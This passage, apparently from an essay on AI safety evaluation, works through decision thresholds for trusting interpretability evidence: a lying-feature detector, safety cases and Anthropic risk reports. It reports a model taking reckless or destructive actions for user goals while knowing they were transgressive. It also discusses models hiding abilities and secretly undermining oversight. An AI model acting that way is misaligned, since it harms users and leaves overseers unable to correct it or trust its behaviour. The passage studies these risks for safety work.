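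For a simple decision, one can calculate the pass mark. Suppose that relying on an explanation gains *B* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, and that not relying on it gains and loses nothing. If the chance of error is *p*, relying on it is worthwhile on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L* > 0, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the explanation only has to be more likely right than wrong. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the chance of error has to be below 1%.

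Here *B* is the gain over the next best option. If a plain probe provides nine-tenths of the benefit, *B* falls from 1 to 0.1, and the limit falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A finding that adds little to a simpler method therefore needs much stronger evidence to justify the same risk.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, argued against Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let somebody else weigh the consequences. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%.

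Heather Douglas gave a more practical reply in 2000. She argued that researchers make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. For example, pathologists who examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about how many tumours they saw. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides, and judging that more of them showed tumours made dioxin look more dangerous.

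Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to count a transcript as a lie, for example when a model playing a secret agent falsely reports that everything is secure. Labelling such cases as fiction could make a detector look better while hiding some real misses. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting results under both labellings, so that people who weigh the possible errors differently can each use them.

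The threshold also depends on who sets *B* and *L*. A developer receives much of the gain from a release, while the public may bear most of the loss from a disaster, so a threshold that looks reasonable to the developer could be far too lenient for everyone else.

### Internal evidence in safety cases

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024 Roger Grosse published some early sketches of safety cases on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, one of them based on mechanistic interpretability. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about them, they came with many disclaimers, including that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. (ASL-4 is one of the levels in Anthropic's safety policy.)

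The interpretability sketch relied on "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these were active more than a handful of times after deployment, Anthropic would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. The lying feature would be useless for this, because its 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms in a million honest transcripts. To produce only five, the rate would have to be 4,000 times lower.

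*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asked how anyone would find such features. Automatic labelling needs examples of text that activates a feature, and harmless text would almost never activate these. Researchers could get examples by training models to misbehave, but the safety case would then rely on the assumption that a model which became dangerous by accident would use the same features.

By October 2025, Anthropic had published only sketches of safety cases and knew of no complete one from another leading developer. It then released a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, concluding that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible (Anthropic, 2025). The investigators relied on the model's limited abilities, its behaviour in tests, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring, and made no significant use of interpretability tools.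 They said that if they had lacked experience with similar models, they would have hoped to rely somewhat more on internal evidence about whether Opus 4 was hiding its abilities.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot safety case as six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The company didn't think it understood the risks well enough to agree on a precise probability, so nobody could check its conclusion against a threshold such as 1%. One lesson was that the usual plan of basing a case on capability, alignment and control didn't work well for current models.

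Interpretability had a larger role in the February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran most of its important tests both with and without steering that made the model less likely to think it was being tested. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught consistent misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but not misalignment that appeared only in contexts nobody had studied.

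To see how much reassurance this provides, suppose that "probably" means 80%, and that a team starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has such goals. If the investigation never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

That reduction is useful, but the result is still above the 1% limit. To get below it, the investigation would have to catch about 91% of models with such goals. Researchers could be 95% confident of at least that rate if they caught 32 deliberately misaligned models in a row, provided those models resembled the ones they are worried about. In the four exercises that Anthropic describes, its auditing methods, which weren't limited to interpretability, identified 15 of 18 models that it had made misbehave. The investigation might leave the 10% almost unchanged if the goals are active only in contexts that researchers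 haven't studied.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview cited the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models as further reassurance about them, after arguments from their behaviour and abilities. Two months later, the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reported that its internal analyses indicated the model knew these actions were transgressive. This finding is evidence that a problem exists, and interpretability is best suited to supporting claims of that kind.

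A safety case needs the opposite kind of claim, that a problem is absent. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's outline of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the report's most important premise is that current models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If that is true, the fact that nobody has observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. If it is false, the lack of observed misalignment is much weaker evidence, and this is when internal evidence could help most. But Anthropic would first need to know how often its internal methods miss a model that is good at hiding misalignment, and it can't learn this from models that hide it badly.

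### Three uses of the lying feature

A team could use the lying feature to suggest a hypothesis, to send transcripts to a human reviewer, or to justify releasing the model. The gains and losses in this table are invented, and the second column assumes that one transcript in 10,000 contains a lie.

| | Suggesting a hypothesis | Triggering human review | Justifying release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an error would be | The feature has no role in lying | The flagged transcript contains no lie | The released model lies too often |
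| Explanatory virtues | Good: simple and testable | Fair: untested on new inputs | Poor: five lies unexplained |
| Five dimensions | Good: necessity is 0.875 | Fair: stability unknown | Poor: completeness and specificity unknown |
| Actionability | Good: suggests clear experiments | Fair: a probe may do as well | Poor: no validated test for absence |
| Highest acceptable chance of error | 91% (*B* = 10, *L* = 1) | 99.7% (*B* = 300, *L* = 1) | 1% (*B* = 1, *L* = 99) |
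| Likely chance of error | Low | 99.5% | Unknown |
| Rely on it? | Yes | Yes, with other checks | No |

Under the figures for human review, the team would accept an alarm that is almost always wrong. Lies are so rare that there are about 210 false alarms for every real one, so the reviews are worthwhile only if catching a lie is worth more than about 210 of them, or 17.5 hours of work at five minutes each. It would be worth that much time to catch a lie that concealed an attack on a real computer system, but not one about whether the model enjoyed a user's poem.

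The feature might still give the developer a reason to postpone a release. Suppose the benefit of postponing if the model is deceiving its auditors is 99 times the harm of postponing if it isn't. The developer should then postpone if the chance of deception is above 1%. At the same rates, a single alarm from the lying feature has only about a 0.5% chance of being real, so it isn't quite enough to justify postponing. If a second check with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate also flags the transcript, the chance rises to about 30%, and the developer should postpone.
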